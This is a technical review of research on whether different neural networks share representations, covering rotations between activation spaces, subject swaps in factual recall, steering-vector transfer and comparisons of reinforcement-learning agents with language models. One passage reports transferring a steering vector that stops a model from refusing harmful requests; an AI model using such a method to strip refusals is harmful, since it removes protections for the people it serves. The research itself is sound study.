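*Z*ᴮ(*Z*ᴬ)ᵀ = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, and *R* = *UV*ᵀ

The decomposition splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch Σ and another rotation, and leaving out the stretch gives *R*. A new donor activation *z* then becomes

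μᴮ + *s* *R*(*z* − μᴬ), where *s* = ‖*Z*ᴮ‖ / ‖*Z*ᴬ‖

so that the converted activations have about the right overall spread. In the four-state example above, this formula turns network A into network B exactly, with *s* = 2. It can't turn network C into A, because C has lost the second coordinate.

A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has over 8 million adjustable numbers, so it can fit a few thousand inputs well without capturing anything general. Only inputs left out of the fitting can show whether it generalizes.

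### Swapping subjects in factual recall

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a rotation and a single scale factor are often enough for one language model to use another's representation of a subject. In one example, the recipient model normally completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". When Cheng and colleagues replaced its activation at "Germany" with a donor model's converted activation at "France", it answered "Paris".

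When a language model recalls a fact, its early and middle layers build a representation of the subject at the subject's last token, and later layers use this representation as a key to look up the answer in the model's weights. Cheng and colleagues exchanged only the key, so the donor supplied the identity of the subject and the recipient had to look up the capital in its own weights.

The researchers used 12 base models (models without chat training) from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, and formed 20 donor–recipient pairs. The 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and for each pair the researchers kept only the facts that both models could recall. They split these facts by subject into three groups. They fitted each rotation on the first group, which had fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the layers on the second, and measured success on the third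 so that the search for the best layers couldn't inflate the results.

In the median pair, 41% of swaps made the recipient give the donor's answer (range 34% to 46%). Random rotations and rotations fitted to shuffled data never exceeded 2.2%. The fairest comparison is overwriting with the recipient's own activation for "France", which needs no conversion but still produced the right answer only 55% of the time. The rotation therefore achieved about three quarters of what was possible by overwriting a single activation.

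Exchanging representations worked only slightly better between models from the same family (median 43%) than between models from different families (median 40%). The best single result, 46%, came from putting activations from GLM-4-9B into Llama-3.1-8B.

More flexible maps rarely helped. Cheng and colleagues counted the pairs in which each alternative was significantly better or worse than the rotation:

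| Alternative map | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (a general linear map) | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Rotation after evening out the variation in each direction | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Small trained network | 1 | 8 | 11 |

Rescaling removed most of ridge regression's disadvantage, which suggests that its main fault was producing vectors of the wrong length. The rescaled version did better than a rotation in four pairs, so a rotation isn't always the best description of how two models differ.

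Rotations also worked in sequence. Converting an activation from model A to B and then to C kept a median 99% of the accuracy of converting it directly from A to C. The problem with networks C and D, which both resembled A but not each other, therefore doesn't seem to arise here. A rotation restricted to the 256 directions in which each model's activations vary most kept a median 74% of the full rotation's accuracy, which means that a small part of the models' representations contains much of what they share.

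A donor model's activation sometimes retrieved a fact that the recipient's own activation did not. Cheng and colleagues studied facts that a recipient stores in its weights but fails to recall, which they call dark memories, and recovered 18% of them with a rotated donor activation.

### Why a rotation is necessary

A transformer's axes are arbitrary, so even two copies of the same design that start from different random weights should need a rotation to align their representations. McCann (2026) tested this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* on two kinds of model. One was a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that learned to match brackets. The other was Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters and nine separately trained public copies.

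McCann compared copies of Pythia-70m using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder identifies which features are present, and its decoder stores a direction for each one. Earlier studies often took a close match between the decoder directions of two models' autoencoders as evidence of shared features. McCann found such a match, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91–0.93 at most layers. But when McCann applied one copy's autoencoder to another copy's activations, it reconstructed them less accurately at most internal layers than predicting the average activation would.

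After a Procrustes rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variance in Pythia-70m and 98–99% in the small transformer. The rotations looked random. A random rotation in *d* dimensions lies at a distance of about √(2*d*) from the identity matrix, which is 32.00 for Pythia's 512 dimensions, and McCann's rotations averaged 31.99. Their eigenvalues also matched those of random rotations.

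A rotation may recover most of the variance just by lining up the overall shape of the data, so a high score is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In the small transformer, random noise with the same average and correlations as the real activations scored 94–98%. McCann also checked whether individual features were active on the same text. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between copies rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it. The copies share some features, but a rotation leaves much of the difference between them unexplained, even though these models differ only in their random seeds.

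McCann's results also show decoder directions matching with cosines above 0.9 before rotation, which shouldn't happen if the copies' axes are randomly rotated. The best match for a random direction among about 4,000 others in 512 dimensions would have a cosine well below 0.2. The high match may be because the autoencoders began training from the same random weights and kept some of that similarity. Whatever the cause, a high decoder match is not good evidence that two models have the same features.

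### Steering one model with another's vector

Researchers can also exchange directions that change behaviour. To make a steering vector, they commonly average a model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract:

*v* = average activation on prompts that show the behaviour − average on prompts that don't

Adding *v* to the activations during a run pushes the model towards the behaviour. An early example was in a maze-solving agent, and the technique is now common in language models.

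Steering vectors transfer badly without a rotation. McCann gave several of the small transformers identical, frozen input and output weights. A vector for bracket depth, which those output weights hold in place, worked equally well in every copy. A vector for invalid sequences needed about four times the strength in the other copies. A third vector, at a strength that had no effect on its own model, cut accuracy in the others by about 18 percentage points. In Pythia-70m, where the copies share no weights, all three vectors McCann tried changed the other copies' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's.

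McCann calls this last pattern "inverted" transfer and describes it as a reversal. However, the Pythia measurement gives only the size of the change in the output, so it shows that a vector from another model is disruptive but not that it pushes the model the opposite way. McCann recommends rotating the vector first, but *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's plainer account of the work, lists the benefit as a prediction still to test.

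Two studies from 2025 had already transferred steering vectors through more flexible maps. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used ten million tokens of text to fit a linear map plus a shift between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. After mapping, a vector that stopped the smaller model from refusing harmful requests had much the same effect on the larger model as a vector made there. The two models belong to one family and share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Bello and colleagues note that a concurrent study had mixed or negative results with such maps. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, reported that a linear map also works for concepts it was not fitted on, and that vectors from smaller models can control larger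 ones.

The best test of the rotated version came in November 2026. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used a method called the Jacobian lens to find a steering vector for every common word. They estimate a matrix *J*, which gives the average effect that a small change at one layer has on the final layer. If *u* is the final-layer direction that makes a word more likely, then

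*v* = *J*ᵀ*u*

is the direction at the earlier layer that does so most strongly. They fitted rotations on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others, in 56 pairings of models from different families.

They compared patterns of side effects. Pushing a model towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", and a transferred vector should produce the same pattern as the recipient's own vector. With the rotation, the rank correlation between the two patterns over 2,499 other words was 0.78 at middle layers and 0.72 at late ones. The best linear map scored 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation did about 92% as well. Shuffled rotations scored about zero. However, a linear map between the models' final-layer word directions, which leaves out everything the earlier layers do, scored 0.68. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the relations among words that any model must learn to predict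 text.

### Does this validate the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?

Two days after *Plato's Key* appeared, Andrew Trask (2026) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* that it had confirmed the hypothesis. Trask infers that separate networks are "converging on the same neurons" and that companies are spending billions of dollars on copies of nearly the same AI. Trask also suggests that capabilities will level off once there are no new concepts to gather, though much of this part of the argument depends on the hypothesis being true.

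The claim that the models have the same neurons is wrong. If they did, researchers could match the neurons one to one without a rotation, which mixes every neuron with every other. *Plato's Key* measures how often a swap changes an answer, so it also provides no basis for Trask's illustration that 99.99% of what a new model learns already exists in earlier ones.

A better argument for Trask's reading is geometric. Murphy and Brostow show that a rotation and a scale factor can convert one set of vectors into another perfectly only if both have the same table of inner products, up to scale. This is also the condition for a CKA of 1, and it is near the strict end of Shi and colleagues' ordering of criteria. But a swap can succeed without meeting this condition. The converted activation only has to be closer to the recipient's "France" than to its "Spain", and the result with 256 directions suggests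 that rough similarity is often enough.

*Plato's Key* also tests only a small part of the hypothesis, which is about networks with different data, objectives and kinds of input. The paper tests one kind of factual recall, and all 12 networks are language models trained to predict text, probably on much of the same text.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared language models that had each learned a single language. Searching one model's representations for the translation of a sentence from another succeeded 0.2% of the time without a map between them and 88.7% of the time with a rotation. More flexible maps brought the vectors closer together on average but found the right translation less often. This supports the idea that models can develop a shared geometry from different texts, although finding a matching sentence is a less demanding test than getting one model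 to use another's representation of it.

The evidence for exchange across different kinds of input is weaker. Murphy and Brostow rotated word vectors from text-only language models into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. When they added the vector for "elephant" minus "dog" to half of a picture containing two dogs, the model reported an elephant only in that half. Across many such tests, it named the new object 92% of the time. But Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, so it could have learned the correspondence between them directly.

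Murphy and Brostow therefore tried 19 image classifiers that had never seen text. Rotated vectors had a positive effect in all 437 pairings with language models, in both directions, but the effect was only 20–23% as large as that of the recipient's own vectors. About two thirds of that effect also went to closely related categories. The language models and the classifiers seem to share a rough arrangement of categories, which is broadly consistent with the similarity scores.

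The results were even worse for DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels. By this method, they matched language models less well than networks with randomised layers did. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the shared structure appears only when a network learns to produce outputs with meanings, such as words or the names of objects. This is discouraging for exchanges with small agents, whose outputs are moves. An agent might still represent places or objects in the same arrangement as a language model, but the way those representations affect its moves would have no obvious counterpart in a model that produces words.

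### Agreement before and after a decision

Even if models can exchange the subject of a factual question, Usama and Chang (2026) argue in *Convergence Without Understanding* that models don't share the steps by which they reason. They gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common sense, and compared the models' activations with CKA. Most of their results come from 14 of the models. The other two, with about 70 billion parameters each, serve as a check on scale.

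The researchers split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode a problem in similar ways but process it differently. But the size of the drop is uncertain, because the paper also reports an average of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

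The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Usama and Chang think that hard problems spread a model's attention thinly over the text, which removes differences between models. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must use similar ones. They proposed this explanation only after seeing the result. If it is right, it would be encouraging for comparisons with small agents, since a puzzle such as Sokoban may also allow few good methods.

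To find out whether shared information has any effect, Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict one model's correct answers and applied it to another. It was right 66% of the time, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. They then deleted the directions the probe relied on, which changed 1.5% of answers in one version of the test and 5.5% in a larger version.

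The test is too narrow to support their inference that shared representations mostly don't drive behaviour. It deletes information about whether the model will be right, which the model may not need in order to answer. A student's sense that a question is hard may predict a wrong answer without causing it. In *Plato's Key*, by contrast, the shared information was the subject of the question, and changing it often changed the answer.

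Usama and Chang found that untrained copies of the models, with random weights, had an average CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for the trained ones. This baseline is their most important result for other comparisons, because a high score between two transformers may have nothing to do with what they learned. They also conclude that models start out similar and training makes them less so.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found a much larger gap of the same kind and explained it differently. For Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, CKA at middle layers was about 0.81 without training and 0.01 with it, but neighbour overlap rose with training, from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA to a few extremely large activations in the trained models. This can't be the whole explanation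 for Usama and Chang's result, because neighbour overlap in their models was also higher without training (0.592 against 0.435). Untrained networks may represent superficial properties of the input in similar ways, such as its length or which words it repeats, and how similar these representations are will depend on the prompts.

Cárdenas Piepereit also tried to exchange representations between models, directing AI agents that wrote and ran the code, analysed the results and drafted the paper. The agents trained a small network to convert activations between models. Among Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, the network picked out the matching question from 20 candidates 45–50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. With FLAN-T5, which reads text in both directions, it did no better than chance.

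Putting the converted activations into a running model was much less successful. With Qwen2 activations in Phi-3, the generated text could be matched to the right question in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%), and in none when the activation came from a different question. Both attempts to transfer into Mistral-7B failed. Even the transfer from Qwen2 to Phi-3 was imprecise. For example, an activation for a question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle.

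Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that exchange depends on architecture. That may be right for FLAN-T5, but it is a doubtful explanation for the failures with Mistral-7B. Cheng and colleagues put activations from Llama-3.1-8B into a Mistral-7B model and changed 34% of its answers, compared with 44% when they used its own activations. Their task was more precise, and they searched for the best layers, whereas Cárdenas Piepereit used the middle layer throughout. The Mistral-7B failures do show that a good match between stored activations doesn't guarantee that a running model can use them. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), which tested Procrustes maps on 30 pairs of models, gives a simple reason why fit and usefulness can differ. Correcting the scale of a rotated representation improved its fit to the target model but didn't change how well probes transferred.

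### Stages across layers

Exchanging representations also requires choosing layers, which is easier if different models go through similar stages. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens and used it to study Claude models. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), that work found one continuous band of middle layers where the lens gives readable results and edits based on it have strong effects.

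Elie's *J-space, open models* extended the analysis to models with public weights. An AI agent ran the experiments almost autonomously and wrote most of the text. Elie, who is not an expert in the field, contributed some of the ideas and discussed parts of the design with the agent. The analysis gives each layer one steering vector for each of 4,096 common tokens, and uses CKA to compare every layer of a model with every other layer. The layers of Qwen3-1.7B fall into a block near the input, a long middle block and a short block near the output.

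Another experiment measured how long a small change at each layer affects later tokens. In all six models that Elie tested, this duration was longest for early layers, dropped sharply about 60–70% of the way through the layers, and was shortest for the last layers. This fits the idea that a model takes in text, works on it and then prepares the next token.

Models with matching stages can still differ within them. When Elie compared different models at the same relative depth, CKA was only about 0.5–0.7, while two separate estimates for the same model gave 0.997. The comparison also covers only language models, which all receive text one token at a time and predict the next token. Finding an input stage and an output stage in a small agent would be weak evidence of shared structure, since any network has them. A long middle block would be stronger evidence, but many small agents have only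 three or four layers, which is too few to contain one.

### What an exchange adds to a score

A similarity score weighs information a network uses and information it ignores equally. Suppose network A in the four-state example chooses its moves using only the first coordinate. It could then use states from network C, which kept only that coordinate. If A chose its moves using the second coordinate instead, states from C would be useless to it. The CKA between A and C is 0.71 in both cases, and only exchanging states would distinguish the two cases.

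Exchanging representations also avoids a problem with similarity scores, which can be high even for untrained networks. Two transformers with random weights can have a CKA of 0.864, but neither will answer "Paris" whatever activation it receives, because a swap succeeds only if the later layers have learned to use the representation.

A failed swap is harder to interpret. The two networks may represent the input differently, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or position, or fitted the map on too few examples. Swapping in the recipient's own activation helps distinguish these explanations, because if that swap fails too, the method is at fault.

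Even a successful swap does not test the donor's later layers. In *Plato's Key*, the recipient's own layers retrieve the capital of France, and the donor's might do it differently. Similarly, a language model that could use a small agent's representation of a maze might still choose its route by a different mechanism from the agent's. None of these studies tried such a swap, because none included a network that had learned to act in a game or maze.

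## Direct comparisons of reinforcement-learning agents with language models

A few studies have measured reinforcement-learning agents and language models in the same way. Most compare both kinds of network with a third thing, such as the symmetries of a task, a standard learning algorithm, or the brain activity of people playing video games.

### Two ways for situations to be alike

Halvagal and colleagues use the symmetries of a task as their yardstick. They illustrate these on a grid of two squares by two, where an agent moves up, down, left or right and gets a reward for reaching the top-right square. Suppose someone flips the grid over the diagonal that runs from bottom left to top right, and also swaps "up" with "right" and "down" with "left". The top-left and bottom-right squares change places, but the task is the same as before. In symbols, the flip is a map *g* on states and actions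 for which

*P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *P*(*gs*, *ga*, *gs*′) and *r*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*gs*, *ga*)

where *P* is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and *r* is the reward. States that such a map exchanges are equivalent, and an agent can treat them as one. The grid has 16 combinations of state and action, but the flip pairs them up, so an agent needs to learn only eight values. The paper calls this MDP symmetry, after the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task.

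An agent can also treat two states alike because it takes the same action in both, which the paper calls policy symmetry. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the three squares outside the goal look like this:

| Square | Best move | Value of that move |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Up or right | 0.9 |
| Bottom right | Up | 1 |
| Top left | Right | 1 |

The bottom-right and top-left squares are MDP-symmetric, but the agent needs to make different moves from them. The two bottom squares are not MDP-symmetric, but an agent that goes up from both has the same policy there.

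### One maze and two objectives

The main experiment used a copy of a labyrinth from research on mice, in which an agent must choose correctly at six forks to reach the goal. After training DQN and PPO, Halvagal and colleagues recorded each network's activations for every position in the maze. They used RSA to compare the average similarity of MDP-symmetric pairs, of pairs with the same best move, and of all pairs. Only the MDP-symmetric pairs stood out as similar in DQN, and only the same-move pairs did in PPO. Both patterns appeared before the networks' performance peaked.

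Only 2.4% of pairs are MDP-symmetric, while 30% share a best move. Of the MDP-symmetric pairs, 62% also share a best move, but only 5% of the same-move pairs are MDP-symmetric. MDP symmetry therefore can't explain PPO's same-move similarity.

PPO's arrangement of the maze must depend on something besides the best move. If its similarities depended only on that, MDP-symmetric pairs should be more alike than average, because they share a best move about twice as often as pairs in general (62% versus 30%). The expected rise is (0.62 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 46% of the rise for same-move pairs, but MDP-symmetric pairs stayed near the average.

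DQN and PPO also learn from different data. DQN uses a store of old experience, while PPO uses only experience from its current policy. To separate the effect of the data from that of the objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with Deep SARSA, which estimates values as DQN does but learns from current experience as PPO does. On a smaller maze with four forks, SARSA showed MDP symmetry, as DQN did. The objective therefore seems to matter more than the source of the data. However, SARSA needed extra rewards for moving closer to the goal, which the paper doesn't mention for the other two agents.

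DQN may have represented MDP-symmetric places alike only because it learned accurate values, which are the same for such places. Halvagal and colleagues explain the result this way. PPO also estimates values, but less accurately, and its policy appears to have been the main influence on the layers that the policy and value outputs share.

The pattern is less clear in other games. In Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the researchers took 500 random states and their left–right mirror images. Only DQN represented mirror images as more alike than random pairs, but both networks grouped states by action, so DQN had both kinds of structure. In Pong, DQN represented top–bottom mirror images as only slightly more alike than random pairs, and PPO grouped states by action only in its last layers. The effect may be weaker in these games because mirror images are probably only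 some of the equivalent states.

Halvagal and colleagues also tested whether the difference affects later learning. They trained agents on one of three Atari games (Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong), replaced the output layer, and trained them on another. Earlier training raised PPO's average score in one of the six combinations and DQN's in five, though once by only 0.01. In the sixth, from Space Invaders to Pong, DQN scored 5.9 instead of 11.8. These two games have mirror symmetries in different directions. Each combination had three runs, and many of the other differences were no larger than the spread between runs. DQN and PPO also differ in other ways, so the experiment shows only a correlation between symmetry and transfer, as Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge.

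If changing the objective can reorganise a network even when its architecture and task stay the same, then agents have no single internal structure that a language model could share. Anyone who claims that language models resemble agents internally therefore has to specify how the agents learned.

### The same test on a language model

Halvagal and colleagues ran their analysis on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters. They gave it a text description of a smaller maze, a tree of 15 places joined by compass directions. They numbered the places at random so that the model couldn't infer the layout from the numbers. Each prompt named a current place and a fixed goal, and the researchers recorded every layer's activations after the token that named the current place.

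They wrote the description in six formats. Places at the same depth in the tree may look alike for trivial reasons, so they counted MDP symmetry only where it exceeded that similarity.

| Description of the maze | Groups places by best move | Shows MDP symmetry beyond depth |
|---|---|---|
| Tree drawn with text characters | Yes | Yes |
| List of connections, in tree order | Yes | Weakly |
| List of connections, shuffled | Yes | No |
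| Each place with its neighbours, shuffled | Yes | No |
| Statements such as "North(7, 3)", shuffled | Yes | No |
| Route from the start to each place, shuffled | Yes | No |

Qwen always resembled PPO and sometimes also DQN. Halvagal and colleagues conclude that a language model can have both kinds of structure at once and that the prompt affects how prominent each is.

Qwen may represent MDP-symmetric places alike just because their numbers are near each other in the prompt. In a tree of this shape with a fixed goal, only eight of the 105 pairs of places are MDP-symmetric, and both members of each pair lie on the same side branch. The drawn tree and the ordered list, the only formats in which the symmetry appeared, print the places on a branch close together. The list of routes supports this explanation, since it makes the structure of the tree explicit but in shuffled order, and it produced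 no MDP symmetry. A comparison with other places printed equally close together would show whether closeness in the prompt is the cause.

The resemblance to PPO may come from the form of the output. PPO produces a probability for each move, and a language model produces a probability for each next token, which in this task should be a direction. Grouping places by what comes next would therefore help both. However, the grouping appeared early in Qwen and continued through all its layers. Its early appearance is surprising because working out a route should take several layers. Repeating the analysis with shuffled moves, or on an untrained copy of the model, would show how much of the early similarity is related to the task.

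Halvagal and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could push language models towards grouping by action, since developers generally use policy-gradient methods related to PPO for this training. Testing this would require taking the same measurements before and after reinforcement learning, not just on one finished model.

### Brain activity as a yardstick

Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, compared models with the brain activity of 32 people playing Atari-style games in a scanner. They tested two vision-language models, which take in images and text, and two "large action models", which are similar models further trained to operate software. They showed each model frames from a participant's game and fitted a regression to predict the participant's brain activity from the model's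 activations.

In the main comparison, without a text prompt, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.029 for the vision-language model and 0.027 for the action model. It was 0.013 for EMPA, a game-playing system that infers the rules of a game, and 0.005 for an agent trained with DDQN, a refinement of DQN. The two larger models still did better when the researchers reduced their activations to eight values, the same number as for EMPA.

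Oota and colleagues infer that models like these learn richer representations of games than traditional reinforcement-learning systems do. Their comparison with DDQN can't support this, because they used only how often the agent chose each action, not the activations of its hidden layers. Even a fair comparison would provide little evidence about whether the agent and the larger models resemble each other, since two networks can match different aspects of the same brain activity.

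Their analysis of prompts is more useful here. They gave the vision-language model the same 126 game levels with nine different prompts and used CKA to compare the representations. CKA between prompts ranged from 0.03 to 0.17. With 126 inputs, unrelated representations with an effective dimension of ten would score 0.08, so some pairs of prompts produced representations with almost no detectable similarity. The range for the action model was 0.05 to 0.25. A researcher who compares an agent with a language model therefore has to specify the prompt as well as the agent's objective.

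Training a model to act may also reorganise it. In the vision-language model, prompts asking for an action and prompts asking for an analysis made similar separate contributions to predicting brain activity (12% and 10% of the explained variance). In the action model, the figures were 26% and −8%, the negative figure meaning that adding the analysis prompt made predictions worse. A second pair of models showed a similar tendency. But the action model was built from an older version of the vision-language model, so the two differ in more than their training to act.

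### Temporal-difference errors in Llama

The temporal-difference error is the signal from which many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn. In Q-learning, the algorithm behind DQN, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of taking action *a* in state *s*. After the agent receives a reward *r* and reaches state *s*′, the error is

δ = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in the new state. The agent then adds αδ to its old estimate, with α setting the speed of learning. For example, if it expects 2 points from a final move and receives 6, the error is 4, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 2.4.

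Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for temporal-difference errors in Llama 3 70B while it learned from rewards in its prompt. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from each of the model's 80 layers, then searched for features that rose and fell with the errors of a Q-learning model given the same experience.

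Llama first played a short game in which it chose left or right twice, and only the second choice earned points. Over 30 rounds it often learned the best sequence, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed at chance. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than a "myopic" version that ignores future rewards, and much better than a model that repeats past choices. A feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. When the researchers set this feature to zero, Llama scored fewer points and behaved less like a Q-learner. When they instead removed the layer 34 feature with the weakest correlation, Llama did not behave less like a Q-learner.

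In the second task, Llama read records of Q-learning agents crossing a 5-by-5 grid and predicted their moves. Its predictions improved as it read, and were better with the true rewards than with random ones. Removing four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the error made the predictions significantly worse, but removing control features made little difference.

A reviewer suggested that Llama might just look up what worked in the best earlier round. On the 5-by-5 grid, this rule predicted the moves almost as well as Llama did. Demircan and colleagues therefore tested a 7-by-7 grid with a new starting point in each round. There, the rule did no better than chance, but Llama still learned to predict the moves.

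The third task had no rewards. Llama predicted each next word in a sequence generated by a random walk around a hidden network of three clusters, each with five words. An agent can use temporal-difference learning to build a successor representation, a table of how often it expects to visit each state in future, with later visits counting for less. Llama's features matched this table better than they matched a table of one-step transitions (highest correlations of 0.62 and 0.49). They also matched the temporal-difference errors (0.60) much better than they matched a simple measure of surprise (0.18). The best possible accuracy was 25%, and removing the feature that best matched the errors cut Llama's from 24.3% to 18.9%.

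The interventions make this stronger evidence than correlations alone. Correlations were similar in Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, although neither model played the first game as well as Llama. But it is less certain that the features encode temporal-difference error than the paper's title suggests. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variation in a signal. The researchers averaged the error over several past steps, and for the first task they chose the number of steps partly because it fitted well. In the grid task, Llama's features also correlated highly with the myopic model's errors, so they may partly track surprise about immediate rewards. Value signals can be misidentified in a similar way, as in a maze-solving transformer whose apparent value signal turned out to be distance. The control was also rather weak, because the feature least related to the error may have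 little to do with the task. An equally active feature unrelated to reward would have been a fairer comparison.

Another problem with treating the result as shared structure is that Demircan and colleagues compared Llama with an algorithm that stores its values in a table, not with the inside of a trained network. In a DQN agent, the training program computes the temporal-difference error and uses it to adjust the weights, so the finished network doesn't need to represent the error. Llama's weights didn't change during these tasks, so anything it learned had to be in its activations. If Llama does compute these errors, it shares that computation with the program that trains an agent, and the trained agent itself may lack it. A small network that also learns within its context would be a better comparison. Demircan and colleagues cite earlier work in which simplified transformers, trained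 on reinforcement-learning problems, learned temporal-difference methods.

Their results are compatible with those of Halvagal and colleagues. One study found value signals in Qwen-2.5-72B, and the other found that its instruction-tuned version groups places mainly by action, but a sparse autoencoder can pick out a feature that accounts for little of the overall similarity between states. The models also had different tasks, since one had to learn from rewards and the other had a complete description of the maze.

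### Language models retrained as agents

An older experiment comes closer to a direct comparison of networks. Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, trained three transformers to control simulated robots from recordings of another agent. One started as GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, one as a similar model that had learned to predict images, and one from random weights. All three received sequences of states, actions and the total reward still to come, and learned to predict the next action. Their scores, on a scale where random actions get 0 and an expert gets 100, were:

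| Simulated robot | From language | From images | From random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79.5 | 2.6 | 67.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 48.4 | 1.3 | 48.6 |
| Walker2D | 71.2 | 4.3 | 71.0 |

The language-trained and randomly initialised networks performed almost equally well on two of the three robots. However, when Takagi compared their layers after training on Hopper, CKA was low throughout. The networks had the same architecture, data and final objective, and differed only in their starting weights. The result suggests that a transformer pre-trained on language can learn to act without acquiring the same representations as one trained only to act.

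The evidence comes from only one training run and 100 samples. It is also hard to judge how low the similarity is without a score for two networks that both started from random weights. A few extremely large activations can also lower CKA, as Cárdenas Piepereit later suggested for other language models.

GPT-2's language training did help in one test. When Takagi let the networks see only the current step, the language-trained one still scored 84 on Hopper, while the other scored about zero. On the other two robots they again performed about equally. GPT-2's weights had changed little during training, although its activations had changed a lot. Takagi proposes that language training had already given GPT-2 some ability to handle context, which it reused for control. If so, language and control can use some of the same mechanisms even when the resulting representations look different.

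### What reinforcement learning changes in a language model

Reinforcement learning might make language models more like agents internally. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) measured its effect by training copies of the same model in two ways on 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer, and the other by supervised fine-tuning, imitating worked solutions from a stronger model. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated much of the analysis on a Llama model.

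Models performed better on other subjects after reinforcement learning than after imitation. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 78.5% before further training, 89.5% after reinforcement learning and 51.8% after imitation.

To compare the models' features, the researchers used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of two models with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate direction *d* for each model, and the length of the direction shows how much the feature contributes to that model. For each feature they computed

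‖*d*(tuned)‖ / (‖*d*(base)‖ + ‖*d*(tuned)‖)

which is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally, and near 1 for a feature found only in the tuned model. Most features were near 0.5 after either kind of training. Imitation produced many features above 0.8 and also left some of the base model's features unused, while reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme.

The paper attributes this contrast to the type of training, but the learning rate for imitation was 50 times the rate for reinforcement learning, which could also explain why imitation changed the model more. The paper also reports that the most distinctive features kept changing during reinforcement learning but settled early during imitation. This finding is doubtful because it relies on matching features between separately trained crosscoders, and the paper elsewhere warns that such features are not directly comparable.

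The researchers then looked for features behind the improvement on other subjects. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right, and found features that were more active in the second model on all five of their test sets. They found 50 such features in the Qwen3 model and 16 in the Qwen2.5 model. Setting them to zero in the reinforcement-trained models made 14–46% of the correct answers wrong. Increasing them in the base models corrected 13–56% of the wrong answers.

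These percentages are less impressive than they look because of how the researchers chose the questions. The reinforcement-trained model had answered all of them correctly and the base model none, so any disturbance could only lower the first score and raise the second. On PIQA, a test the researchers did not use to select the features, the intervention corrected 28% and 33% of the base models' errors. But PIQA questions have two options, so a model guessing at random would have corrected about half. Changing an equal number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to the ones the researchers found.

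The finding that most features survive reinforcement learning is more secure, although it covers only one middle layer of fairly small models and one kind of reward. It implies that most of what such a model shares with a small agent was probably there before reinforcement learning.

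## Maps of an environment built from context

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained and analysed a small network that learns from experience in its input, as Llama did in Demircan and colleagues' tests. The network learns its way around unfamiliar mazes by reading records of earlier exploration, and its activations come to mirror each maze's layout. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that large language models do something similar with a graph of words. These two findings are the closest match so far between a small agent and language models.

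### An agent that learns a maze from its input

In-context reinforcement learning means improving at a task from experience supplied in the input, with no change to the weights. Fang and Rajan's agent does this with a GPT-2-style transformer that has three layers and 512-dimensional vectors. Each token in its input records one step of a mostly random walk through a maze:

(state, action, next state, reward)

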